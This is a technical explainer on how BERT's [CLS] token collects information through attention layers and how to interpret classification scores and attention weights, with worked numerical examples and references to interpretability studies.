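# How BERT's classification token gathers information from the input, and how to read the score computed from it

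## The encoder and its classification token

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) is a neural network that Google released in October 2018. It converts a text into lists of numbers, from which a small added layer can compute a classification. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) placed an extra symbol, written [CLS] for "classification", in front of every input and computed each classification from the numbers that the network produces at that position. The symbol does not stand for any word, so all its information about the text has to come from the other positions, through a mechanism called attention.

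### From text to vectors

BERT first splits a text into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000 words and word pieces. A common word is usually one token, while a rarer word is split into pieces. In an example from Devlin and colleagues, "flightless" becomes "flight" and "##less", where the hash marks show that the piece continues a word. BERT also marks the input's structure with two special tokens, placing [CLS] at the start of every input and [SEP] at the end of each text segment.

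A question with one candidate answer therefore takes the form "[CLS] question [SEP] answer [SEP]". With the question "what do cats drink?" and the answer "milk", the packed input looks like this:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | [CLS] | what | do | cats | drink | ? | [SEP] | milk | [SEP] |
| Segment | A | A | A | A | A | A | A | B | B |

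For each column, the network looks up three vectors, one for the token, one for its segment and one for its position, and adds them to get the column's starting vector. Each vector is a list of numbers (768 in the smaller of the two original models) learned in training. The segment embedding marks whether the token belongs to the question or the answer. The position embedding supplies word order, which attention alone would ignore. Without it, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would give the same [CLS] vector. The table of positions stops at 512 tokens, so a longer question and answer do not fit.

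The [CLS] token is always in segment A at position 0, so its starting vector is the same for every input. Any difference between two final [CLS] vectors therefore comes from what attention brought in from the other tokens.

### Layers, heads and the direction of reading

The starting vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer replaces the vector at every position with an updated one of the same length, called the position's hidden vector at that layer. BERT-base has 12 layers, hidden vectors of 768 numbers and about 110 million parameters. BERT-large has 24 layers, hidden vectors of 1,024 numbers and 340 million parameters.

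Self-attention is the part of a layer that moves information between positions. It turns each position's hidden vector into three shorter vectors, called the query, the key and the value. The better one position's query matches another's key, the larger the share, or attention weight, that the first position gives to the second. For each position, self-attention then adds up the values of all positions, each multiplied by its weight, and uses the total to update that position's hidden vector. The next section gives the equations. After self-attention, a feed-forward block transforms each position's vector separately.

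Every layer runs this procedure several times in parallel, in what are called heads, each with its own learned way of forming queries, keys and values. BERT-base has 12 heads per layer, which divide the 768 dimensions equally, so each head has 64. The whole network has 144 heads, each with its own set of attention weights.

In BERT, every position can give weight to every other position, left or right. This is what "bidirectional" means, and what Devlin and colleagues mean by an encoder. In models that write text, such as the GPT series, each position can use only itself and the positions to its left, because the words to the right do not exist yet during generation. A [CLS] token at the front would be useless in such a model, because it could attend only to itself and its final vector would be the same for every text. Engineers who build a scorer on a left-to-right model therefore use the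 final vector of the last token, the only position that can use the whole text. In the practitioner's guide *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, Roitman (2026) describes reward models that score a chatbot's replies this way.

Devlin and colleagues measured the effect of this restriction by training two versions of BERT-base on the same data, one bidirectional and one left-to-right, both without the sentence-pair task described below. The left-to-right version was 9 points less accurate at judging whether two sentences paraphrase each other (77.5% against 86.5%). It also scored about 10 points lower at finding answers in a passage, as measured by F1, which reflects overlap with the correct answer. On the sentiment of film reviews, it scored only half a point lower. The two large drops were on tasks that require matching one text against another, and judging a candidate answer to a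 question requires this too.

ModernBERT, a 2024 redesign of BERT, alternates between layers with full bidirectional attention and layers where each token attends only to its neighbours in a 128-token window. In the windowed layers, the [CLS] token receives no information directly from the far end of a long text.

### Two pre-training tasks

BERT's parameters started out random, and Devlin and colleagues trained them in two stages. The first stage, pre-training, used two tasks that need no human labels, on text containing 800 million words from books and 2.5 billion words from English Wikipedia.

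The main training task is predicting masked words. A left-to-right model can learn by predicting each next word, but this would be trivial in a bidirectional network, because the word to predict can leak back to its own position through the other positions. The training procedure therefore picks 15% of the tokens at random and trains the network to predict the originals. It replaces 80% of the picked tokens with a special mask token and 10% with a random word, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. For example, "my dog is hairy" might become "my dog is [MASK]" or "my dog is apple", or stay the same, and the correct prediction for the fourth word is always "hairy". The procedure includes random and unchanged words because the mask token never appears in later use. They also mean that the network might have to predict any ordinary word in the input, so it has to keep a usable representation of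 all of them.

The other task is next-sentence prediction. The network receives two stretches of text, A and B, in the packed format shown above. B follows A in the source half of the time and otherwise comes from elsewhere in the corpus. For example, "The man went to the store" forms a true pair with "he bought a gallon of milk" and a false pair with "penguins are flightless birds". A small output layer uses the final [CLS] vector to predict whether B follows A.

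Only next-sentence prediction trains the final [CLS] vector directly. In masked-word prediction, the error depends on the final vectors at the positions chosen for prediction. The final [CLS] vector feeds into none of these, so the error does not depend on how well it summarises the text. The masked-word task still affects the [CLS] token indirectly, because all positions share the same layer parameters and the other positions can draw on the [CLS] vectors of earlier layers.

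Next-sentence prediction rewards a rather narrow skill. The finished model got 97% to 98% of the pairs right, and it could probably spot many of the false ones from a change of topic. Devlin and colleagues warn in a footnote that the token's output vector "is not a meaningful sentence representation without fine-tuning". Researchers disagree about whether the task is worth including at all. When Devlin and colleagues removed it, BERT-base fell from 88.4% to 84.9% at recognising whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and by 0.6 points or less on the four other tasks they tested. RoBERTa, a 2019 successor, dropped next-sentence prediction and was trained for longer on more data, and Roitman reports substantial gains across benchmarks. Because several things changed at once, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the task, but it does show that a model can do very well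 with a classification token whose output had no training of its own before fine-tuning.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, the second stage, turns the final [CLS] vector into a basis for decisions. A developer adds a small output layer on top of the pre-trained model's [CLS] vector and continues training on labelled examples of one task. This layer, which a later section covers, has 3 × 768 weights for a classification with three labels, and for multiple choice Devlin and colleagues needed only a single extra vector. Training also adjusts all 110 million pre-trained parameters, including those that produce the queries, keys and values, so the attention that gathers information into the [CLS] vector changes along with the output layer.

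Fine-tuning takes much less compute than pre-training. Devlin and colleagues used two to four passes over the labelled data, and reported that any result in their paper takes an hour or less on one of Google's cloud processors. Each task gets its own fine-tuned copy, so two models called "BERT" can store quite different information in the [CLS] vector.

It is easy to skip this stage by mistake because the software runs without it. Sample code on the *BERT* page of Hugging Face's library documentation loads the original model into a multiple-choice wrapper and scores two answers about how Italians eat pizza. According to a comment in the code, the linear classifier still needs training. Until then, the output layer has random weights, so the scores are meaningless.

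### Where these encoders work in 2026

Encoders are still heavily used for tasks where the output is a choice rather than text, though text-generating models get most of the public attention. BERT-base alone had 90 million downloads from Hugging Face in March 2025, according to *Seq vs Seq* (2025). *Map of Encoders* (2026) charts sentence encoders by similarity and finds BERT models spread across the chart.

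Encoders are used mostly for classification, such as spotting spam or sorting support requests, and for reranking, in which a fast search method collects candidate documents and an encoder then scores each one together with the query. Roitman cites Walmart's product search as a large deployment of BERT-based rerankers. The newest use is in compact decision models, which pick one option from a list that changes with every request, such as which tool a software agent should call or whether a passage supports a claim. In *Joint or Per-Option?*, Stekel (2026) trained six such encoders, with 17 million to 1 billion parameters. The smallest answered a typical request in about 14 milliseconds on 16 processor threads, while an older classifier with 435 million parameters took 728. The older model was slower partly because it is larger and partly because it needs a separate pass for every option.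 The scores in Stekel's models are computed from a marker in front of each option, not from the [CLS] token, so interpreting an encoder's output requires knowing which position it uses.

### Three numbers that are easy to confuse

A multiple-choice encoder yields numbers of three kinds, and two of them look alike.

| | What it belongs to | Possible values | What sums to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | A pair of positions in one head of one layer | 0 to 1 | The weights that one position gives out in one head |
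| Option score | One answer option | Any number, including negative ones | Nothing |
| Option probability | One answer option among its rivals | 0 to 1 | The probabilities of all options for the question |

Attention weights and option probabilities look alike because both come out of a softmax, a function that turns any set of numbers into positive shares of 1. But an attention weight is the share of one position's input that comes from a given token, while an option probability is the share the model assigns to one of the possible answers. A weight of 0.7 from the [CLS] token to "milk" means that "milk" supplies 70% of what the [CLS] position takes in through that head, not that the model gives "milk" a 70% chance of being right. The nine-token example above produces only one option score, but 81 attention weights in each head and 11,664 in the whole of BERT-base, of which 1,296 belong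 to the [CLS] token.

The option score is the raw output, before any softmax across the options. Suppose three answers, each encoded in its own pass, score 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. The softmax turns these scores into probabilities of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. Scores of −3.0, −4.0 and −4.9 give the same probabilities, because only the differences between scores matter. Removing the third answer raises the first answer's probability to about 0.73 but leaves its score at 2.0. Software libraries do not always make it clear which number they return. Hugging Face's multiple-choice model, for example, returns attention weights after their softmax but option scores before theirs.

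### Two meanings of "attention-derived score"

The phrase "attention-derived score" can refer to two different computations. In one, attention helps build the final [CLS] vector, and an output layer computes the score from that vector. *On Commonsense Cues in BERT for Solving Commonsense Tasks* (2020) uses this method for questions with five candidate answers. BERT produces a final [CLS] vector from each of five packed inputs, a linear layer computes a score from each vector, and the model chooses the answer with the highest score. The attention weights have no further role in the choice, and the study analyses them separately.

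The other computation uses the attention weights directly. In *Attention Is (not) All You Need for Commonsense Reasoning*, Klein and Nabi (2019) used BERT-base without any fine-tuning to work out what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too small", the candidates for "it" are the trophy and the suitcase. Their Maximum Attention Score compares the attention between "it" and each candidate in each of the 144 heads, keeping the larger value and setting the other to zero. A candidate's score is the sum of its kept values divided by the sum of the kept values for all candidates.

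An invented example with three heads shows that rule can change the answer. Suppose the trophy's weights are 0.30, 0.05 and 0.10, and the suitcase's are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.12. The trophy has the larger weight only in the first head, so its total is 0.30. The suitcase has the larger weight in the other two, so its total is 0.32. Dividing each total by their sum gives the suitcase a score of 0.52 and the trophy 0.48. Adding all the weights instead would put the trophy ahead, 0.45 to 0.42.

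Klein and Nabi's method scored 60.3%, where guessing gives 50%, on 273 Winograd schemas, which are pronoun puzzles of this kind. On a set of 60 related questions it scored 68.3%, one question more than the best earlier system (66.7%). So the weights carry some information about the answer, but not much in this form. A later method in *It's All in the Heads* (2021) also scores answers from attention heads but adds training on the task and does significantly better.

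A score computed from the [CLS] vector is the model's actual output, and fine-tuning has pushed it towards the right answers. Explaining that score by the attention weights is risky because they leave out the values they multiply, the feed-forward blocks and the output layer. Anyone can trace a score computed from the attention weights back to particular heads and words, but it depends on a rule that a researcher chose for combining the weights. In Klein and Nabi's version, the model was also never trained to express its answer through these weights. Their scores lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1 over the candidates, so they are easy to mistake for the candidates' probabilities.

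## How each layer computes the [CLS] vector

Each BERT layer applies self-attention and then a feed-forward block. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this design, called the transformer, for machine translation, and Devlin and colleagues adopted it for BERT almost unchanged.

The equations below use the sizes of BERT-base. The row vector x_j holds the 768 numbers that enter the layer at position j, and [CLS] is at position 0. The layer applies the same equations to every other position, with that position's vector in place of x_0.

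### Queries, keys and attention weights

In each head, three learned matrices turn the incoming vectors into shorter ones of 64 numbers:

query of [CLS]: q = x_0 W_Q + b_Q

key of position j: k_j = x_j W_K + b_K

value of position j: v_j = x_j W_V + b_V

Each matrix has 768 rows and 64 columns, and each b is a learned constant vector, called a bias.

The match between the [CLS] query and a key is their dot product: the head multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. It then divides by the square root of 64, which is 8, and a softmax turns the results into attention weights:

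s_j = (q · k_j) / 8

weight(j) = exp(s_j) / (sum of exp(s_m) over all positions m)

Suppose the input has three tokens ([CLS], one word and [SEP]) with scaled matches of 0, 1.10 and 1.79. Their exponentials are about 1, 3 and 6, which add up to 10, so the weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6.

The division by 8 keeps the softmax from giving nearly all the weight to one token. If the numbers in a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has a variance of 64, so its typical size is 8. Without the division, the matches in the example would be 0, 8.8 and 14.3, and [SEP] would get 99.6% of the weight. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that such a one-sided softmax makes training harder, because its output barely changes when the matches change slightly.

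The [CLS] starting vector is the same for every input, so the [CLS] query in the first layer is too. A token's match with that query depends only on its own word, position and segment, and the rest of the text affects its weight only by taking up a share of the total. A question that mentions drinking therefore cannot improve the match for "milk" in a first-layer head. From the second layer on, the [CLS] vector already contains some information from the text and the other tokens' keys reflect their context, so the matches can depend on how the question and the answer relate to each other.

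### A head's output as a sum of contributions

The head adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight. A fourth matrix, W_O, with 64 rows and 768 columns, then brings the total back to full length:

head output = (sum over j of weight(j) v_j) W_O

Because matrix multiplication is linear, multiplying each value by W_O first and adding afterwards gives the same result. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, used this to rewrite the output as

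head output = sum over j of weight(j) f(x_j), where f(x) = (x W_V + b_V) W_O

Here f(x_j) is the transformed vector of position j, and weight(j) f(x_j) is that position's contribution. The length of the contribution is the weight times the length of the transformed vector. An attention map shows only the weight, so a token with a large weight can contribute very little if its transformed vector is short.

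The three-token example shows how far the two can diverge. The vectors have three numbers here instead of 768.

| Position | Weight | Transformed vector | Contribution | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 0.1 | (1, 0, 0) | (0.10, 0, 0) | 0.10 |
| Word | 0.3 | (2, 1, −1) | (0.60, 0.30, −0.30) | 0.73 |
| [SEP] | 0.6 | (0.1, −0.1, 0) | (0.06, −0.06, 0) | 0.08 |
| Sum | 1.0 | | (0.76, 0.24, −0.30) | 0.85 |

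[SEP] has the largest weight but contributes the least. The word contributes almost nine times as much with half the weight. The example is invented, but Kobayashi and colleagues found the same pattern for [SEP] in BERT-base, as the next section describes.

A token that contributes little can still matter. Without [SEP], the other two tokens would split the weight in the same proportion as before, 0.25 to 0.75, and the head's output would be (1.75, 0.75, −0.75), 2.4 times as long. So [SEP] affects this head mainly by taking up most of the weight, which weakens the word's contribution. The contribution formula only breaks down the output for one particular input, so it does not predict the output for an input with a token missing.

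In the formula, each token's contribution also includes a share of a constant vector that has nothing to do with the token. Since the weights sum to 1, the bias b_V always adds the same vector, b_V W_O, to the head's output, however the head distributes its weight.

### Heads, residual connection and normalisation

The layer adds up the outputs of all 12 heads. "Attention Is All You Need" describes this step as joining the 12 short outputs end to end and multiplying them by one large matrix, which gives the same result because each head's W_O is a slice of that matrix. A position's total contribution is therefore the sum of its contributions in all 12 heads.

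Averaging the 12 attention weights cannot replace this sum, because each head has its own f. Suppose two heads each give a word a weight of 0.5, and its transformed vector is (1, 0, 0) in one head and (−1, 0, 0) in the other. The two contributions add up to zero, although the average weight is 0.5.

Next, the residual connection adds the old [CLS] vector:

y = x_0 + sum over heads and positions of weight(j) f(x_j)

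Layer normalisation then subtracts the mean of y's numbers from each of them and divides the results by the numbers' standard deviation. It then multiplies each result by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. In the example, with a single head and an old [CLS] vector of (1, 0, 2), y is (1.76, 0.24, 1.70), which has a mean of 1.23 and a standard deviation of 0.70. If all gains are 1 and all biases are 0, the normalised vector is about (0.75, −1.41, 0.66).

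The old vector is added to the new one without being multiplied by any attention weight. In the example, [CLS] gives itself a weight of only 0.1, yet most of its new vector still comes from its old one. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) gives an exact way to measure how much comes from the old vector. Subtracting the mean is linear, and every part of y is divided by the same standard deviation, so each part can be normalised separately by subtracting its own mean and dividing by the standard deviation of the whole of y. Apart from the learned bias, the results add up to the normalised vector.

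| Part of y | Before normalisation | Length | After normalisation | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old [CLS] vector (residual) | (1, 0, 2) | 2.24 | (0, −1.42, 1.42) | 2.01 |
| [CLS] through attention | (0.10, 0, 0) | 0.10 | (0.09, −0.05, −0.05) | 0.12 |
| Word | (0.60, 0.30, −0.30) | 0.73 | (0.57, 0.14, −0.71) | 0.92 |
| [SEP] | (0.06, −0.06, 0) | 0.08 | (0.09, −0.09, 0) | 0.12 |

Normalisation changes the order of the smallest contributions. [SEP] contributes less than [CLS] before normalisation and very slightly more after it (0.121 against 0.116), because subtracting the mean removes whatever a contribution adds equally to all dimensions. The subtraction shortens the [CLS] contribution, (0.10, 0, 0), but leaves the [SEP] contribution unchanged because its mean is zero. A ranking of tokens by contribution can therefore depend on whether the analyst measures before or after normalisation.

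Kobayashi and colleagues compare new information with old by dividing the length of the total contribution from other positions by the sum of that length and the length of the contribution from the position itself. This ratio is 0.32 in the example, and they measured an average of about 0.19 in BERT-base.

### The feed-forward block

The last step in the layer works on each position separately. Writing z for the normalised vector from the attention step, the new [CLS] vector is

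new x_0 = normalise(z + FFN(z)), where FFN(z) = GELU(z W_1 + b_1) W_2 + b_2

W_1 expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, and W_2 reduces them back to 768. The GELU function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. W_1 and W_2 together hold about 4.7 million weights, twice as many as the layer's attention matrices.

The feed-forward block moves nothing between tokens, but it does transform the information already in the [CLS] vector. To finish the example, suppose the block has a single unit, which adds the first and third numbers of the vector after the attention step, (0.75, −1.41, 0.66). The sum is 1.41, and GELU turns it into 1.30. If the block then adds 1.30 to the second number and subtracts it from the third, the layer's final output after normalisation is (1.31, −0.19, −1.12). The third number has changed from clearly positive to clearly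 negative, which a reader couldn't tell from the attention weights.

After the feed-forward block, the [CLS] vector can no longer be divided exactly among the tokens, because the block's activation function, GELU, is not linear. GELU turns 1 into 0.84 and 2 into 1.95. If "drink" and "milk" each add 1 to the input of the same unit, the unit's output is 1.95, but the outputs for each word alone would add up to only 1.68. The extra 0.27 arises only when both words are present, so it can't be assigned to either one alone. Judging answers requires such effects, since whether "milk" is right depends on the question. But any method that divides the final vector among single tokens has to allocate them by some convention. Kobayashi and colleagues left the feed-forward block out of their 2021 analysis, so their exact split covers only the attention step.

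One attention head's output is exactly a weighted sum over all positions, which is how textbooks often describe attention. The sum is over the transformed vectors f(x_j), not the hidden vectors themselves. The combined output of all 12 heads is also a sum over positions, but each position has a separate weight in each head. The full layer also includes the residual connection, both normalisations and the feed-forward block, which the textbook description omits.

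### Indirect routes to the [CLS] position

After the first layer, the vector at the position of "drink" contains contributions from the other tokens as well as from "drink" itself. When [CLS] gives weight to that position in the second layer, it takes in all of these contributions. Information from a word can therefore reach [CLS] even if [CLS] never gives any weight to that word's position.

The calculation below uses three tokens from the earlier example, [CLS], "drink" and "milk", with starting vectors c, d and m. To keep the arithmetic short, each layer has one head, no normalisation and no feed-forward block, and f leaves vectors unchanged. The weights are as follows.

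| Layer | Position that gives the weight | To [CLS] | To "drink" | To "milk" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "drink" | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 1 | [CLS] | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | [CLS] | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |

(A real softmax never gives exactly 0, but it can come very close.) With the residual connection, the first layer produces

"drink": d + 0.2c + 0.3d + 0.5m = 0.2c + 1.3d + 0.5m

[CLS]: c + 0.9c + 0.1d = 1.9c + 0.1d

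and the second layer produces

[CLS]: 1.2 (1.9c + 0.1d) + 0.8 (0.2c + 1.3d + 0.5m) = 2.44c + 1.16d + 0.4m

The weight from [CLS] to "drink" was 0.8, and the weight from "drink" to "milk" was 0.5, so the final [CLS] vector contains 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 of "milk". Someone who looked only at the weights from [CLS] would conclude that the answer, "milk", did not affect the score.

In a deep network, such routes far outnumber the direct ones. A route from a token to the final [CLS] vector passes through one position after each of the first 11 layers of BERT-base. With nine tokens, there are 9¹¹, or about 31 billion, possible routes from each token. Attention rollout, which a later section covers, sums over all of them by multiplying the layers' attention matrices.

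Trained models do rely on indirect routes. The best evidence comes from cross-encoders, which search engines use for reranking. The query and the document take the places of the question and the answer in the packed input, and the score is computed from the final [CLS] vector. In *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25*, Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025) studied a 12-layer cross-encoder based on a compact model called MiniLM. They made pairs of documents that differ by one word, such as "Quebec is a small city in Canada." with and without a second "Quebec" at the end. The extra word raises the score, and they looked for the heads that transmit this effect.

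To find out, they used a technique called path patching. They ran the model on the shorter document but replaced one head's output with its output for the longer one. They let this change affect only one later component at a time and held everything else fixed. If the score rose, the path from the head to that component mattered.

The path they found has three stages. Heads in the early layers match words in the document with the same or similar words in the query. Two heads in layers 8 and 9 then spread information about the query's rarer words across all the query tokens. Finally, four heads in layer 10 move the result from the query tokens to [CLS]. In three of these heads, [CLS] gives more weight to rarer query words, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.88, while the fourth mostly covers common words. Adding "Toronto" instead of a second "Quebec" affected the score through the same four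 heads, so the path also works for words that are only related. The layer 10 weights from [CLS] therefore fall on words in the query, even though a word in the document raised the score.

Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2026), in *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?*, tested whether this generalises. They examined the same MiniLM model and two larger ones, based on BERT-base and BERT-large, on search data from familiar and unfamiliar subject areas. One of their methods divides the input into five parts ([CLS], the query, the document and the two [SEP] tokens), which gives 25 directions for attention. They trained masks to block as much attention as possible while preserving the model's predictions. The masks caused no statistically significant loss in ranking quality, so the directions left open are sufficient for ranking.

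In all three models, the early and middle layers mainly exchange information within and between the query and the document. Later layers move it to the query tokens, and only the last few layers move it to [CLS]. A second method, which uses gradients to estimate each head's importance, gave broadly similar results. In the MiniLM model, [CLS] receives information mostly from the query, which agrees with Lu and colleagues' result, but in the two BERT models it receives information from both the query and the document. The evidence is weakest for the largest model, where the masks were hard to train.

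None of these models answers multiple-choice questions. An encoder that scores question-answer pairs has the same kind of layers, input and output position, so some information probably also reaches its [CLS] vector indirectly, through other tokens, but those tokens could well be different.

### Which attention weights matter in the last layer

The attention weights of one head form a matrix with one row per position, containing the weights that this position gives out. When the output layer uses only the final [CLS] vector, the [CLS] row is the only row in the last layer that can affect the score. The proof traces the computation backwards:

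1. The score is a function of the final [CLS] vector and nothing else.
2. The feed-forward block and both normalisations work on one position at a time. The final [CLS] vector therefore depends only on y, the sum of the old [CLS] vector and the heads' outputs at the [CLS] position.
3. The formula for y contains the vectors x_j that enter the last layer and the weights that [CLS] gives to them. It does not contain the weights that any other position gives out.
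4. The vectors x_j come from the layer before, so no weight in the last layer can affect them.

In the last layer, only the attention weights in the [CLS] rows affect the score, so replacing all the other rows with arbitrary numbers would not change it. For the nine-token question about cats, the [CLS] rows contain 108 of the 972 attention weights in BERT-base's last layer. The other tokens still matter in this layer because their vectors supply keys and values.

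In every layer before the last, the other rows can also affect the score. For example, the attention weights in the "drink" row of layer 11 shape the vector at that position, and layer 12 uses that vector to compute a key and a value for [CLS] to attend to. In the nine-token example, 9,504 weights outside the [CLS] rows can affect the score in this way, compared with 1,296 inside them.

Attention maps of a classifier's last layer often show how words attend to one another. Even when these patterns look sensible, they cannot explain the score, because it is computed from the final [CLS] vector, which does not depend on them. For the same reason, fine-tuning did not train them for the task. They mattered during pre-training, when BERT predicted masked words from the final vectors at other positions, and they are partly left over from that stage.

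*Attention Flows* (DeRose, Wang and Berger, 2020) presents a visualisation tool that follows this structure. It starts from [CLS] alone in layer 12 and selects the tokens to which [CLS] gives high weight. It then selects the tokens to which those give high weight in layer 11, and continues down to the first layer. This leaves out the irrelevant rows and includes indirect routes. But the tool selects tokens by weight, not by contribution, so it could present a [SEP] like the one in the numerical example as important.

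A [CLS] classifier uses only one position's output from the last layer, so programmers can also save computation there. The Hugging Face code for MosaicBERT, a faster variant of BERT, has an option to specify which positions the last layer should output. That layer still has to compute keys and values for every token, but it can skip the queries and feed-forward blocks for all but [CLS]. In BERT-base, this would save roughly 7% of the total work on a long input.

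The proof fails if the output layer uses any position other than [CLS]. In Stekel's decision models, for example, the option markers' rows are the ones that matter in the last layer.

### What changes in ModernBERT

Newer encoders keep queries, keys, values and the softmax but rearrange some of the steps around them. Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024), in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*, presented ModernBERT, which normalises vectors before each block instead of after it:

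y = x_0 + attention output, computed from normalised vectors

new x_0 = y + FFN(normalise(y))

This arrangement helps to stabilise training and makes the [CLS] vector easier to break down into its components. Each block in ModernBERT only adds to the vector, whereas every normalisation in BERT rescales everything accumulated so far. Before the final normalisation, the [CLS] vector of the 22-layer model is therefore exactly the sum of 45 vectors: the starting vector, 22 attention outputs and 22 feed-forward outputs. In the earlier example, the vector after the attention step would stay at (1.76, 0.24, 1.70).

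ModernBERT also has no biases in its attention matrices, so the transformed vector is the normalised input times W_V and W_O, without the constant part that BERT's formula divides among the tokens. ModernBERT rotates the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, whereas BERT adds a position vector at the start. A token's position therefore affects how much weight it gets but does not enter its value directly.

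A larger change for [CLS] is that most layers are local. The configuration code from Hugging Face (2024) makes the first layer and every third layer after it global, so 8 of the 22 layers in the base model are global, and 10 of the 28 in the large model. In the other layers, the 128-token window extends 64 tokens to each side. [CLS] comes first, so it can give weight only to itself and the next 64 tokens. This makes no difference for a short question and answer, because everything fits in the window.

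In a long text, local layers can carry information from distant words to [CLS] only through other tokens. If all layers were local, information could move at most 64 positions per layer, and it would take 128 layers to get from the end of an 8,192-token input to [CLS]. Vaswani and colleagues noted this drawback of restricted attention in 2017. Global layers solve the problem because they let information from the last word reach [CLS] directly, or reach a token near the start, from which [CLS] picks it up in the next local layer. Warner and colleagues compared this design with full attention in every layer and found that it performed identically on downstream tasks, even after training on 100 billion tokens, and was much faster.

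The last layer uses global attention in both sizes of ModernBERT, so the final [CLS] row covers the whole input. According to Hugging Face's *ModernBERT* documentation page, the classifier can use either the final [CLS] vector, which is the library's default, or the mean of the final vectors at all positions. A copy of ModernBERT-base's configuration file on Hugging Face is set to use the mean. With that setting, every row of the last attention matrix can affect the classifier's score, not just the [CLS] row.

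## What a trained [CLS] vector contains, and when another summary works better

Every BERT model follows the equations in the previous section, but the content of its [CLS] vector depends on its learned parameters, so researchers have to measure it. Most of the measurements below come from BERT-base after pre-training and before fine-tuning, which is the form developers receive. Fine-tuning changes the last layers most.

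### Attention to tokens without meaning

Much of BERT's attention goes to tokens that carry no information about a text's topic. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) ran BERT-base on 1,000 Wikipedia passages, each containing two consecutive paragraphs and at most 128 tokens, and recorded the attention weights of all 144 heads. Many heads in the early layers give high weight to [CLS], many in the middle layers to [SEP], and many in the deep layers to full stops and commas. In layers 6 to 10, [SEP] receives more than half of all attention. If all tokens were weighted equally, the two [SEP] tokens in a 128-token passage would together receive 1.6%.

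These averages include the attention weights from every position. Heavy attention to [CLS] in the early layers therefore shows how much weight other tokens place on [CLS], not what [CLS] gathers from them. In the first layer, this attention gives the other tokens no information about the text, because [CLS] starts with the same vector for every input.

Clark and colleagues considered two explanations for the attention to [SEP]. The one that fits their evidence better is that a head puts its weight on [SEP] when no other token is relevant, because its weights have to sum to 1. For example, one head in layer 8 links direct objects to their verbs, and for words that are not nouns it puts most of its weight on [SEP]. The other explanation is that [SEP] collects a summary of its text segment for other positions to use. In that case, [SEP] should spread its own attention across the segment, but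 it gives more than 90% to itself and the other [SEP].

Clark and colleagues tested the second explanation by computing how much BERT's error on masked words would change if each attention weight changed slightly. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to [SEP] becomes high, changing the weights on [SEP] makes very little difference. They concluded that this attention is probably a "no-op", an operation that does nothing.

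Clark and colleagues also measured the entropy of attention from [CLS] separately, which shows how evenly a head spreads its weights. In most layers, [CLS] spreads its attention about as widely as other positions do. In the last layer, its average entropy rises to 3.89 nats, equivalent to an equal split over about 49 tokens. They connect this to next-sentence prediction, which uses the final [CLS] vector and so encourages the model to gather information from the whole input. But entropy describes only the weights, and a head with widely spread weights can still bring in information mainly from a few tokens.

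### Large weights on short vectors

Kobayashi and colleagues (2020) measured both factors in a token's contribution, the attention weight and the length of the transformed vector, on 992 Wikipedia sequences prepared by Clark and colleagues, averaging 122 tokens each. [CLS], [SEP], full stops and commas again received large weights, but their contributions were generally small.

This is because large weights on these tokens tend to go with short vectors. The table gives the rank correlation between weight and vector length, where −1 means a larger weight always goes with a shorter vector and 0 means no relationship.

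| Token that receives the weight | Correlation between weight and vector length |
|---|---|
| [SEP] | −0.69 |
| [CLS] | −0.34 |
| Full stops and commas | −0.25 |
| All other tokens | −0.06 |

The cancellation is strong for [SEP], which supports the no-op explanation, but much weaker for [CLS]. It hardly exists for ordinary words, so attention weights do not systematically overstate their contribution. The weights are still imprecise because vector lengths vary within a head, with a standard deviation of 22% of the mean in an average head. If two words receive the same weight, but one word's vector is one standard deviation longer than the mean and the other's is one standard deviation shorter, the first word contributes almost 1.6 times as much.

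Part of this variation follows word frequency. Kobayashi and colleagues ranked words from most to least common and found that a word's rank had a correlation of 0.75 with the length of its transformed vector, but only 0.06 with its attention weight. Without special tokens and punctuation, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.28. BERT therefore reduces the contribution of common words mainly by shortening their vectors. In "what do cats drink?", "cats" would typically contribute more than "do" even if both received the same attention weight, and an attention map would not show the difference.

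Like the figures from Clark and colleagues, these results combine attention from all positions, and [CLS] is only one of about 122 in each sequence. They show that attention maps overstate the contribution of [SEP], but they don't show which words contribute to the [CLS] vector.

### How much a position takes in at each layer

In an attention map, almost all the weight goes to other positions, but Kobayashi and colleagues (2021) estimated that the share a position takes in from others is only about 19%. They calculated this share in five ways to show where the difference comes from.

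| What the calculation includes | Average share from other positions |
|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1% |
| Contributions | 85.2% |
| Attention weights, with the residual connection assumed to supply half | 48.6% |
| Contributions and the actual residual vector | 22.3% |
| Contributions, the actual residual vector and normalisation | 18.8% |

The largest correction comes from the residual connection, which carries a vector with a much larger norm than the one attention produces. Attention rollout usually makes the assumption in the third row, so it overstates how much positions mix in a typical layer.

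The average was stable across 25 copies of BERT-base trained from different random starting points, at 17.5% with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. Film reviews, news and sentence pairs gave almost the same figures as Wikipedia. The average varies more with model size. It is 14.9% in BERT-large and 37.3% in BERT-tiny, which has only two layers. Individual positions in BERT-base range from 1.3% to 61.3%.

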